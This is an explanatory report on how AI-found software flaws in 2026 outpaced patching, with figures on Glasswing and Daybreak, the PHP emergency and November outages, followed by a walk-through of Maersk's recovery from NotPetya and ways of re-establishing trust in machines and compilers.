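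Most organisations paid for their own Y2K repairs, and their suppliers had good reason to deliver patches because customers would otherwise have sued them. The volunteers who maintain open-source code have no paying customers. Krikorian noted that Anthropic had offered a group of more than 50 large organisations $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and had offered open-source security groups $4 million. Many of the volunteers did not yet have access to the model. He wanted every company that ships open-source code in its products to help pay the maintainers, and AI companies to lend the maintainers engineers as well as models. Such funding is hard to arrange because thousands of companies may use the same piece of code, and each would benefit from its repair but would rather another company paid.

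## Finding and fixing software flaws at the scale of 2026

AI models made software flaws easy to find in 2026, but to protect users, someone still has to check that each flaw is real, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and install the patch on every machine that runs the program. People do most of this work, and by November they were receiving reports of flaws much faster than they could fix them.

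### One flaw from discovery to installation

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library (ready-made code that programmers build into their products) for encrypting connections. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. A customer visiting a fake bank website would have seen nothing wrong. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from May, describes this flaw and the steps between finding such flaws and fixing them.

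The model's findings are unconfirmed at first. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, reproduces the fault, reassesses its severity and checks whether a fix already exists. The reviewer then writes a report for the program's maintainers. Some maintainers prefer to get the raw findings and check them themselves.

Whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who then write and test a patch. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes out sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average excludes flaws that haven't been patched. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they were short of time and were already getting masses of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

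When the patch is ready, the maintainers release it and often list the flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number. Installation can take much longer. A router maker that uses wolfSSL has to build the corrected version into its own software, test the result and send out an update, and then the router's owner has to install it.

The release also starts a race between attackers and users, because a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Suppose the old version of a program copies a name into a space that holds 32 characters, and the new version first checks the name's length. Anyone who compares the two can see that a longer name causes trouble in the old version, which most users are still running. The code of commercial software is secret, so an attacker has to compare the finished program files. That used to take skill and patience,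 but an AI model can now do this sort of work. Delaying the written explanation of the flaw for 45 days therefore hides less than it used to, since the patch is already public.

### What Glasswing and Daybreak have fixed

Anthropic's roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and keeps a public tally of reports and patches. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

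| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the 164 days between these two counts, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 outstanding flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more. The backlog on actual machines is larger, because these figures count a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

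The queue of possible flaws that have yet to reach maintainers is even longer. By November, about 28,000 had neither been reviewed by outside firms nor been sent straight to a maintainer. Of the candidates the firms had reviewed, 94 per cent were real. Anthropic says this human checking limits the speed of the whole process, and that many confirmed flaws are waiting because nobody has had time to report them.

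In May Anthropic explained the small number of patches partly by noting that most reports were still within their 90-day window. That explanation no longer applies to the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share is probably somewhat lower. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered its totals in November after discovering that many of its reports were duplicates.

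In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May update, complaining that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures they could not check. Anthropic does publish a "hash" of each finding, a kind of fingerprint that will let outsiders confirm later that nobody has altered the report. But Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, went through the records in September and reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the summary counted 421 patched flaws and the detailed ledger only 202.

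Garrity also found that the model overrates its discoveries. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Another 18 flaws already had patches when Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports sat in the queue, and some of those people may be attackers.

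Companies fix flaws in their own code far faster than volunteers fix flaws in open-source software. In the first three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, or about 30 times the rate for the open-source flaws, although many of the flaws the companies patched may have been less serious. A company can tell its own engineers to install a fix, while Anthropic can only ask the volunteers who maintain open-source code to do so.

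OpenAI's Daybreak programme is meant to reduce the volunteers' work. In one part, Patch the Planet, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check the model's findings, then write and test patches before handing them over. In the first week they proposed 64 fixes and filed 51 reports across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak* gives later totals of 1,885 issues in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers accepted 458.

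About 24 per cent of the issues OpenAI identified have led to an accepted patch, compared with 12 per cent of those Anthropic reported. The real gap may be wider, since OpenAI's total includes issues that nobody has validated yet. But OpenAI works with far fewer projects, and their maintainers had agreed to take part. Handing over a finished patch seems to help, but writing one takes skilled engineers, and there aren't enough of them for every program.

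### A hundred thousand flaws

The CVE catalogue passed 100,000 new entries for the year on 13 November. VulnCheck counted 100,222 that afternoon, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, while another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning and 48,150 for the whole of 2025. The number of flaws published each month rose from 4,275 in January to 9,756 in July and 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). A June forecast, reported in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, put the whole year's total at 66,000, but the count passed that in September.

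Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Glasswing directly accounts for little of it, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the year's entries, about half of one per cent. Many other researchers and companies are searching code with their own AI tools. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, such as organisations clearing old backlogs of unlisted flaws, and warns that more catalogued flaws do not necessarily mean more risk. Most of the flaws existed before anyone listed them, and many entries record a repair.

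Attackers exploit only a small share of discovered flaws, about 1.4 per cent according to VulnCheck, which says the share has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, twice as many flaws are under attack, perhaps 1,400 compared with about 670 in 2025. CISA's narrower catalogue of exploited flaws grew by 324 between January and 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). By either measure, attackers are exploiting more flaws, though the number hasn't grown faster than the number discovered.

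For the people who install patches, the number that arrive at once matters most. Microsoft releases most of its fixes on one Tuesday each month. It fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 in October 2026, a record (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). The 622 it fixed in July 2026 had also been a record (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). In November 2026 it fixed 1,252.

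*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed. Few organisations can do that, and when large banks do, fewer contractors are left for everyone else.

### Installing before the attackers arrive

Estimates differ on how quickly organisations have to install patches. Attar and Habib put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation at 11 days. Carrier Management (2026) cites Alexander Leslie, an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future, who puts it at 24 hours, down from 72 in 2025. The two estimates presumably cover different sets of flaws. Both leave out the large majority of flaws, which attackers never exploit.

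Suppose a company installs updates once a month. A fix released on a random day waits 15 days on average before anyone starts on it, which is too late by the 11-day estimate. If the company installs updates weekly and tests them for two days, the average delay falls to five and a half days. That is well within 11 days but far too slow for 24 hours. Only automatic installation, or a temporary protection such as a filter that blocks the attack, works that quickly.

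Nobody can give 1,252 fixes such treatment, and nobody needs to. If 1.4 per cent of them matter to attackers, that is about 18, but no one knows in advance which 18. Organisations usually begin with the flaws that have the highest severity scores, but a severe flaw in a machine with no internet connection may be less urgent than a moderate one in the company's login page. The NCSC's call for patches within hours covers only internet-facing systems, which seems a sensible way to divide the work, though it requires organisations to know which of their systems face the internet.

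### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 two flaws turned up in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites, and nearly everyone had to fix them at once. Both had existed for more than a decade and could let an attacker run commands on a web server. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, called the finding one of the most consequential security discoveries AI had made.

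The security firm Calif found one of the two PHP flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI then spent two months coordinating a secret response. PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes. Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared protections to defend some websites before their owners had installed anything.

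News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). The maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October. The same day, *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Several European governments took websites offline as a precaution, so the public lost some services without any attack. Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unpatched, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

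The rapid coordination went well. The patches and some of the protections were ready together, and the feared wave of break-ins had not come within the first week. It's hard to know how much the planning helped prevent break-ins, since attackers may have been slow. Wiz's independent discovery of the flaws is less comforting, because it suggests that a capable attacker could have found them in the same two months.

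OpenAI has since turned the experience into a five-stage plan for similar cases, in which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, 2026). But the PHP response took two months and a coalition of companies to handle two flaws, and the CVE catalogue gained 1,439 flaws rated critical in November alone. Staffing can also be thin. The foundation that supports PHP has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time (Washington Spectator, *Patch work*, 2026). Four weeks after the PHP patches, news broke of another big flaw, this time in Java, a language that most large American companies use.

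### When the repair breaks something

Patches sometimes cause failures of their own, and installing more of them makes this more likely. Imagine that each of the 1,252 fixes in Microsoft's November update had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of breaking something. The chance that none of them did would be 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,252 times, or about 29 per cent. The chance of at least one break would therefore be

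1 − 0.999^1252 ≈ 71 per cent.

The same calculation gives a risk of about 16 per cent for the 170 fixes of October 2025. Each of the 1,252 fixes would have to be about seven times safer to bring the risk back to that level, and there is now less time to test each one.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the 0.1 per cent is invented. No organisation uses every Microsoft product, and a company that needs only 200 of the fixes would face a risk of about 18 per cent. The fixes also aren't independent. They arrive in bundles, and two that are harmless separately may clash, which raises the risk. But if failures cluster, with one bad bundle causing five faults at once, the chance of any failure is lower than 71 per cent for the same average number of faults. The failures might also range in severity from a crooked printer margin to a dead payment system.

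Bad updates are most serious when they make many organisations fail together. Thousands of companies can install the same update and break on the same day, as happened in 2024 with a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike. A company can reduce the danger by updating a few machines first and watching them for a day or two, but its other machines remain exposed in the meantime.

Between 12 and 17 November a series of large American organisations lost important systems, and many people thought they were seeing this kind of failure. None of the organisations called it an attack. The evidence that patches were to blame varies widely from case to case.

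Microsoft's email service failed on Thursday 12 November and stayed down for nearly a day. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the failure left 450 million users without their inboxes. Microsoft blamed two bugs in the software that runs its network, one about three months old and one that had appeared the day before. Heavy traffic and reduced server capacity triggered the older bug, and more than 80 per cent of the company's network gateway servers stopped responding. Engineers' attempt to redirect the traffic overwhelmed the healthy servers and spread the failure to at least 74 countries. The older bug can't have come from the November patches. The newer one could have come from a rushed fix, but Microsoft's explanation doesn't establish that. Within days criminals were sending fake outage notices to steal passwords.

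On Friday the 13th, the Federal Aviation Administration lost radar data and aircraft communications, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The agency traced the failure to a router at its site in El Dorado, Arkansas. This outage is the hardest to blame on patches, since routers also fail for ordinary reasons. A few days later, several applications that United Airlines pilots use failed for only half an hour, affecting fewer than 150 flights.

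JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo then all had outages in the week of the 16th, and Chase customers had trouble accessing their money. On Tuesday the 17th, the internal network that National Security Agency (NSA) staff use to exchange classified information, NSANet, failed during scheduled maintenance. The agency said its most important work continued, but did not publicly give a cause.

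Three people familiar with the conversations told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes to AI-found flaws for temporarily overwhelming their systems. Stanciuc, who relayed the story, had not verified it. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also told Forlini that botched patches had played a part in the NSA and bank outages. This partly supports the story, but the senator's office may well have been relying on the same conversations.

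The administration's account was more confusing. Officials said that the outages were not connected. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks but attributed the failures to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before. These statements can both be true. If ten companies each rush their patches and three make mistakes, no attacker or shared fault links the three failures, but the rush still explains why so many happened in one week. Rushed patching is the best explanation so far for the outages at the banks and the NSA. It is a possible explanation for Microsoft's outage, but there is little reason to believe it explains the aviation agency's.

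Experts drew different lessons from the outages. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, called them a failure of implementation, because the person who approves a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems that the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered them an unavoidable stage, like closing a cracked bridge for repairs before it collapses. That comparison is fair for an email service but works less well for air traffic control, where the people responsible would want to know that planes can still land during an outage.

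### What the patches do not reach

Industrial equipment is the hardest to patch. A controller in a water works may run for 20 years, and installing an update can mean stopping the plant. Operators wait for planned maintenance, which may come once a year, and often for the manufacturer to confirm that the update is safe for that model. Anthropic's list of findings includes a serious flaw in open62541, a library that factory machines use to exchange data. The flaw now has an entry in the CVE catalogue, but each manufacturer that uses the library still has to update its own products. For a machine patched once a year, the difference between 11 days and 24 hours hardly matters. The operator has to protect it in some other way, usually by keeping attackers from reaching it.

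Abandoned software has no one to receive reports of its flaws. Its author may have lost interest, or the company that sold it may have closed. An AI model could write a patch, but no one has the authority to release it, and users have no reason to trust a stranger's version. They can replace the program or disconnect the machine that runs it, but many don't know they have the program because it sits inside another product.

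Small organisations can get patches but lack the people to manage them. A dentist's practice may have no list of its computers and no one who would notice an urgent warning. Automatic updates help a lot, though they mean accepting whatever the supplier sends. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for local governments, community banks, operators of critical infrastructure and others with little money for security. This should help organisations with a technician who can use it, but a practice that can't install ordinary updates will get little from a tool that finds more flaws.

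### Whether the flood will peak

Steinhauer expects discoveries of flaws to follow a bell curve, falling after a peak as companies repair the underlying faults. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, said in early November that he already saw signs of a peak. The argument for expecting a decline is that old code contains a finite number of flaws and each repair removes one for good.

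Epoch AI's monthly counts seem to support them. The total grew by 26 per cent in August, 22 per cent in September, 14 per cent in October and only 1 per cent in November. Flaws rated critical peaked in August at 1,814.

But a flat count can also mean that the people who process the flaws are working at full capacity. Help Net Security reported in the summer that dips in the count often came from staff holidays or illness, because people were the bottleneck. With some 28,000 of Anthropic's candidates still waiting, limited capacity seems the likelier explanation for November. The fall in critical flaws is better evidence of a peak, but reviewers deal with the worst findings first, so later months would look milder even without a peak. The first five days of December brought 3,291 new entries, a faster daily rate than November's.

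Stronger models also keep finding more. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws in the kernel, or core, of an unnamed popular operating system. Each would let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control over it. On 4 November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run that confirmed 948 such flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. At about the same time, Torvalds spoke of a peak, but Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, reportedly expected a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months that would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

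The disagreement depends on how many new flaws programmers add, as a simple model shows. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each new generation of AI finds half of those that remain. If nobody adds new code, the number found falls from 500 to 250 to 125, consistent with Steinhauer's bell curve. If programmers add 200 new flaws between generations, the number found falls from 500 to 350 to 275 and eventually levels off at 200. That long-run level depends on how many flaws programmers add, regardless of how many the program had at the start. Attar and Habib expect AI coding tools to increase the number of new flaws, even if each line of code is slightly safer than before.

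The flood of software flaws will end sooner if programmers catch them before releasing the code. The AI models that find flaws in released software can also check new code as people write it, which takes much less work than repairing it on a million machines. The strongest form of checking is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property. Unlike a test, which tries only selected inputs, a proof covers every input within its stated limits, and a computer can check each step.

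Writing machine-checked proofs about code used to take too much work for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. For a library used with RISC-V chips, for example, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Anthropic described the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

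Memory errors make up most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list, so proofs like these could remove whole groups of flaws at once. They would also prevent stronger models from finding more flaws of the same kind, which testing cannot guarantee. But 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software that an economy runs on, and each proof covers only the stated properties and conditions. The example above does not cover programs that do several things at once, or larger inputs. Users still have to install the verified version, and that version won't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

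## How an organisation rebuilds after destructive malware

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya wrecked nearly all the Windows computers at Maersk, a Danish company that was then the world's largest container shipping line. Maersk rebuilt its main systems within weeks and, unlike most victims, has talked openly about how it did so. Its managers made some good decisions under pressure, but they were also lucky in a way that other companies can't count on.

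### How NotPetya got through Maersk

Five governments have blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, which was aimed at Ukraine. The attackers took over the server that distributed updates for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and used it to send out the malware. The journalist Andy Greenberg told the podcast Darknet Diaries that he knew of only one Maersk computer with the program, in the company's Odessa office. From there the malware copied passwords from each machine's memory and used them to log in to other machines, where it found more. It also exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched, but even a fully patched computer was in danger if it accepted a stolen administrator password.

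NotPetya did most of its damage at Maersk within seven minutes, according to Andy Powell, who became the company's security chief a year later (*Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Dark Reading). Adam Banks, who led the response, ordered a shutdown of the whole network, which he recalled took six to eight hours (*#Infosec2025*, Infosecurity Magazine). Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

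### The order of the work

A rebuild has roughly eight steps. Some can overlap, but most have to wait for something else.

| Step | What staff need | What they must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect | A network map and someone with the authority to give the order | Nothing |
| Set up safe communications | Phone numbers on paper, and devices outside the company's network | Nothing |
| Find how far the intruder got | Logs, a list of machines and a sample of the malware | Disconnection, so that the damage stops spreading |
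| Rebuild the identity system | A copy from before the break-in | An estimate of when the break-in began |
| Prepare clean machines | Installation media and spare equipment | Knowledge of how the malware spreads |
| Restore data | Known-good copies and an index to them | Clean machines and working logins |
| Reconnect | A record of which systems rely on which | Checks on each restored system |
| Reconcile paper records | Dated, numbered forms | A database restored to a known moment |

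The NCSC's guidance *What To Do When Cyber-Attacks Disrupt Your Organisation*, published in late July 2026, covers the same ground. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance to Aid Incident Response and Recovery* describes its three stages. In the first hours and days, managers defend what is left, decide who is in charge and get control of communications. They then work towards "minimum viable operations", which is much the same as minimum service, using temporary workarounds if necessary. Last, they return to normal, which includes fixing whatever let the attacker in.

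In the middle stage, the firm must decide which parts of the business have to work first, and many firms have never done this. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written down how to recover*, complained that most continuity plans list whom to call and where the backups are, but not these priorities. Without them, technicians tend to restore whatever is easiest or whatever the most insistent manager asks for.

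### Disconnecting and regaining contact

Disconnection usually fails because it is too slow. Maersk's shutdown took at least 50 times as long as NotPetya needed to do most of its damage. Ukraine's Health Ministry unplugged its network early on the day of the attack and probably escaped the worst. Disconnecting late still helps because it protects the surviving machines and stops the malware from infecting new ones as technicians build them.

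A disconnected company also loses its usual means of organising a response. Maersk's desk phones ran over the dead network, and staff mobile phones had lost their contact lists, which came from the company's email system. An assistant wrote phone numbers on a sheet of paper for Banks. Employees set up WhatsApp groups on their own phones, and Powell was surprised to find WhatsApp the most useful technology of the recovery.

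Using the parts of the old system that still work may be worse than having nothing. An intruder who can read the company's email will learn which accounts the team means to close and when. New accounts on outside services avoid this, but someone has to check by telephone or in person that the people joining are colleagues. The team must also keep its recovery plan somewhere safe, and the NCSC has urged firms to keep theirs on paper, according to Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*.

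### Finding how far the intruder got

Investigators have to find out how the malware spreads, which machines it reached and when the intruder first got in. Maersk's technology chief, Adam Banks, sent a few analysts to a nearby café to get online and find out whether the company was the intended target. The consultancy Deloitte analysed the malware to work out how to stop it from reinfecting rebuilt machines.

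The date an intruder first got in determines which backups are safe. Suppose an intruder enters on 1 March and erases everything on 30 April, and the company keeps daily backups for 30 days. The oldest backup dates from 31 March, so every backup may contain the intruder's hidden programs and extra accounts, and restoring any of them could let the intruder back in. If the logs also go back only 30 days, the company can't see that the break-in came before its oldest backup. Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest* recommends daily records of the identity system's health for this reason.

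Restoring from an older backup is safer but loses more work. A company can reduce the loss by reinstalling programs from the makers' original copies and taking only the data from its most recent backup. Data such as a customer list can't usually run as a program, so it is much less likely to let the intruder back in. It may still be false if the intruder altered it before the backup was made, for example by changing bank account numbers. If the intruder is as patient as Volt Typhoon, the company may have no backup from before the break-in.

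Attackers also target backups. Microsoft's *The inCREDible attack* describes a break-in in which the intruder ran destructive malware against the victim company's backup servers on the fourth day. NotPetya wiped the online copies of Maersk's identity system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's cyber intelligence agency, therefore tells operators of critical infrastructure to plan for having no ordinary backups they can trust, and to keep tested copies offline.

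Paying for a decryption key may not spare an organisation the work of rebuilding. NCSC's *Responding to a cyber incident* warns that payment does not guarantee that victims will get their data back. NotPetya displayed a demand for $300 per computer, but investigators soon concluded that payment wouldn't recover the files and that the malware was really a wiper.

Even a working decryption key would only reverse the encryption. The intruder's hidden accounts would still be there, the stolen passwords would still work, and nobody would know which files had changed before the encryption. Maersk would still have had to inspect and secure each machine after unlocking it. Microsoft cracked the key for one of Maersk's computers, but this took 22,000 hours of computing, and each machine had its own key. At that rate, cracking the keys for all 49,000 machines would have taken 100,000 processors about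 15 months.

### Rebuilding the identity system

Almost no system can return to normal use until people and programs can log in. Maersk's logins depended on more than a hundred domain controllers, the servers that run Active Directory. Each held a copy of the others' data, which protects against the failure of one or two but not against malware that reaches them all at once.

One copy survived because a power cut in West Africa had taken its server offline, though accounts differ on where. Greenberg says the server was in Ghana, where the connection was too slow to send the data to the recovery centre in Maidenhead, near London. In his account, the Ghanaian staff lacked the right visas, so they flew to Nigeria and handed the data to colleagues from London, who took it back to England. Banks and Powell both say the server was in Lagos, Nigeria, and Banks remembers the company jet collecting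 the drive. BTW Media's *The day global shipping lost its digital memory* cautions that the Ghana story comes from journalism, not an official investigation. The handover in Nigeria may have caused the confusion. Maersk had no other copy, and Banks thinks this one saved up to four weeks.

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* sets out how to rebuild from such a copy. Technicians restore one domain controller for each part of the organisation, starting with the part that the rest depend on. They keep each one's network cable unplugged while they check its data, and if the data is damaged they start again with another backup. They then connect the restored servers on an isolated network and confirm that the servers exchange data correctly before joining them to the real network. After making fresh backups, they can add the remaining servers.

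If an intruder has stolen the passwords stored in a clean copy, a system restored from that copy will still accept them. Staff therefore have to change every administrator's password, as well as the password of krbtgt, a special account whose key protects the tickets that prove a user has logged in. An intruder with that key can forge tickets for anyone. Active Directory stores both the current and the previous password for this account, so staff must reset it twice before the stolen one stops working.

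Restoring an old copy can also give people access by accident. Active Directory gives each user an identity number, and files record which numbers may open them. If a payroll clerk joined the day after the backup and received number 5,001, the restored system has no record of the clerk and may give 5,001 to the next new employee. If that employee is a warehouse worker, they can then open the payroll files. Microsoft recommends skipping ahead by 100,000 numbers to prevent this.

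Maersk took nine days to recover its Active Directory. Powell called this "not good enough" and thought companies should aim for 24 hours. But when a live intruder has been using the identity system, Microsoft estimates that a large firm needs about six weeks to regain control. The work includes finding every account with nearly unlimited powers, often hundreds of them, and usually cutting these to fewer than ten. The team prepares its changes in advance and makes the last ones in a short burst, because an intruder who saw accounts closing one by one could open new ones. NotPetya spread automatically, and no public report suggests that Maersk also had to evict a person from its network. An attack that combined destructive malware with a live intruder would probably take much longer to recover from.

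### Preparing machines and restoring data

Technicians need a few clean computers before they start work on the identity system. If an administrator types the new master password on an infected laptop, the intruder gets the new password too. Microsoft's recovery teams build temporary workstations for administrators and keep them separate from the company's identity system until the intruder is gone.

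For everyone else, Maersk installed a fresh copy of Windows instead of trying to clean the infected machines, which Banks believes saved eight to ten days. It trained sales and support staff to do the installations so that specialists could work on harder problems. The company planned to send the software out on USB sticks, but shops didn't have enough of them. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte then sent the files over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. Maersk also bought laptops from high street shops, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

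A hurried reinstallation can copy the original weakness onto thousands of machines. If the master copy lacks a patch or sets the same administrator password on every machine, the malware can spread as it did before. To prevent this, Deloitte checked the security of more than 1,200 new servers in ten days.

Maersk was luckier with its business data. NotPetya attacked only Windows, so the mainframes, Linux machines and main storage survived, along with usable backups. But Maersk lost the index it needed to find data in those backups, because the index was on an infected server. Backups can also fail because the password that unlocks them is in a system that no longer runs, and a company usually discovers such problems only when it tries to restore something. Microsoft advises regular practice at restoring identity systems in a laboratory, and the NCSC wants organisations to rehearse rebuilding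 as well as write plans for it.

In January 2018 Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). He thought the work would normally take six months.

Maersk's recovery probably took longer than the ten days Snabe gave. Deloitte describes five weeks to rebuild the core systems, including more than 60,000 laptops, and Banks said the business took three months to recover fully. These figures are consistent if Maersk restored something like minimum service after ten days, its core systems after five weeks and full operation after three months. An organisation that uses Snabe's figure to plan for a ten-day outage would be preparing only for the first of these stages.

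### Reconnecting and catching up with the paper

A restored system can do useful work only when the systems it relies on are back. A port's gate, for example, needs the container database, which needs the identity system. If the identity system takes three days to restore and check, the database two and the gate one, and each must wait for the one before, the gate opens after six days however many technicians the company hires.

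Sometimes two systems each need the other to be running before they can be restored. The passwords needed to rebuild the identity system may be in a digital vault that staff can open only by logging in through the identity system. A printed copy of the passwords in a safe solves this, but only if someone notices the problem beforehand. Reconnection also fails when a manager in a hurry plugs in one unchecked machine and the infection starts again.

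During the rebuild, work continues by hand. Maersk could not take new orders the day after the attack, its commercial chief told Reuters (Fortune, 2017). Seventeen of its port terminals had stopped letting lorries in, and tens of thousands of vehicles queued outside. The ships could still sail, but nobody had a list of what was in their containers. Staff checked by hand and gave priority to refrigerated cargo and urgent medicines.

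Snabe said that Maersk's volume fell by only 20 per cent while it was working essentially without computers, CIO Dive reported. That figure somewhat overstates what the manual effort achieved, because many containers were already at sea when the attack came, and a container that arrives a week late still counts towards the volume. The company estimated that the attack reduced its profits by $250 million to $300 million, mostly through business it lost in July and August.

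Each job done by hand leaves a record that someone must later enter into the restored system. Suppose staff restore the database to its state on Monday night, but a lorry collected a container on Tuesday and only a paper form recorded it. The database will still list the container as being in the yard, and staff may offer it to someone else. Clerks have to enter each form once, in order, so the forms need times and numbers. Some forms will be missing or illegible, so staff also have to count what is in the yard.

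The counting may also reveal records that an intruder falsified before the attack, which no check of the computers themselves can do. The false entries may not match what is in the yard, the bank's records or the customers' own books.

### How a machine can be trusted again

Reinstalling Windows from scratch removes malware from a computer's disk, provided the installation files are clean. Staff should get the files from media made before the break-in, or download them outside the affected network and compare their hash with the one Microsoft publishes. The published hash is useless if it comes through the same suspect network as the files.

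The computer also contains firmware, small programs stored on its chips that run before Windows starts. Reinstalling Windows does not change them. In 2018 the security firm ESET found malware called LoJax that hid in firmware and remained even after the hard disk was replaced. Technicians can overwrite the firmware with the maker's version or compare the two. But infected firmware may send false data to a program running on the same machine, so the most reliable check is to read the chip with a separate device. This requires opening the computer, which few companies could do for 45,000 machines. They would do it for the most important ones and perhaps replace others. For industrial controllers, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping offline copies of the firmware and settings, and storing spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly.

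Makers also sign their software digitally. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered the file since the maker signed it, but not that the maker's own computers were clean. In 2020 attackers inserted a back door into an update from the American company SolarWinds while the company's computers were assembling the program, and SolarWinds unknowingly signed the result.

Reproducible builds are a defence against this. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into the file that a computer runs. Normally two people who compile the same source get slightly different files, because the compiler adds things like the date. If the makers remove those differences, anyone who compiles the source should get an identical file. Several independent groups can then publish the hashes they get, and an attacker would have to corrupt all of them. The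 volunteers behind Debian, a popular version of Linux, have made most of its packages reproducible.

All of this assumes that the compiler translates source code faithfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how it might not. Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the change. So the attacker adds a second change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into any new compiler it produces. The attacker compiles this version once and then deletes both changes from the source. Reading the source no longer reveals them, and recompiling everything does not remove them, because each new compiler gets them from the one that compiled it.

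David A. Wheeler's partial answer is called diverse double-compiling. To check a compiler, A, a tester compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, should behave as A's source specifies, but its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code differently. The tester then uses B to compile A's source again, producing C. If A faithfully reflects that source, and its makers built it by having it compile itself, C should match A byte for byte. If A contains Thompson's tricks, C will lack them, so the two files will differ.

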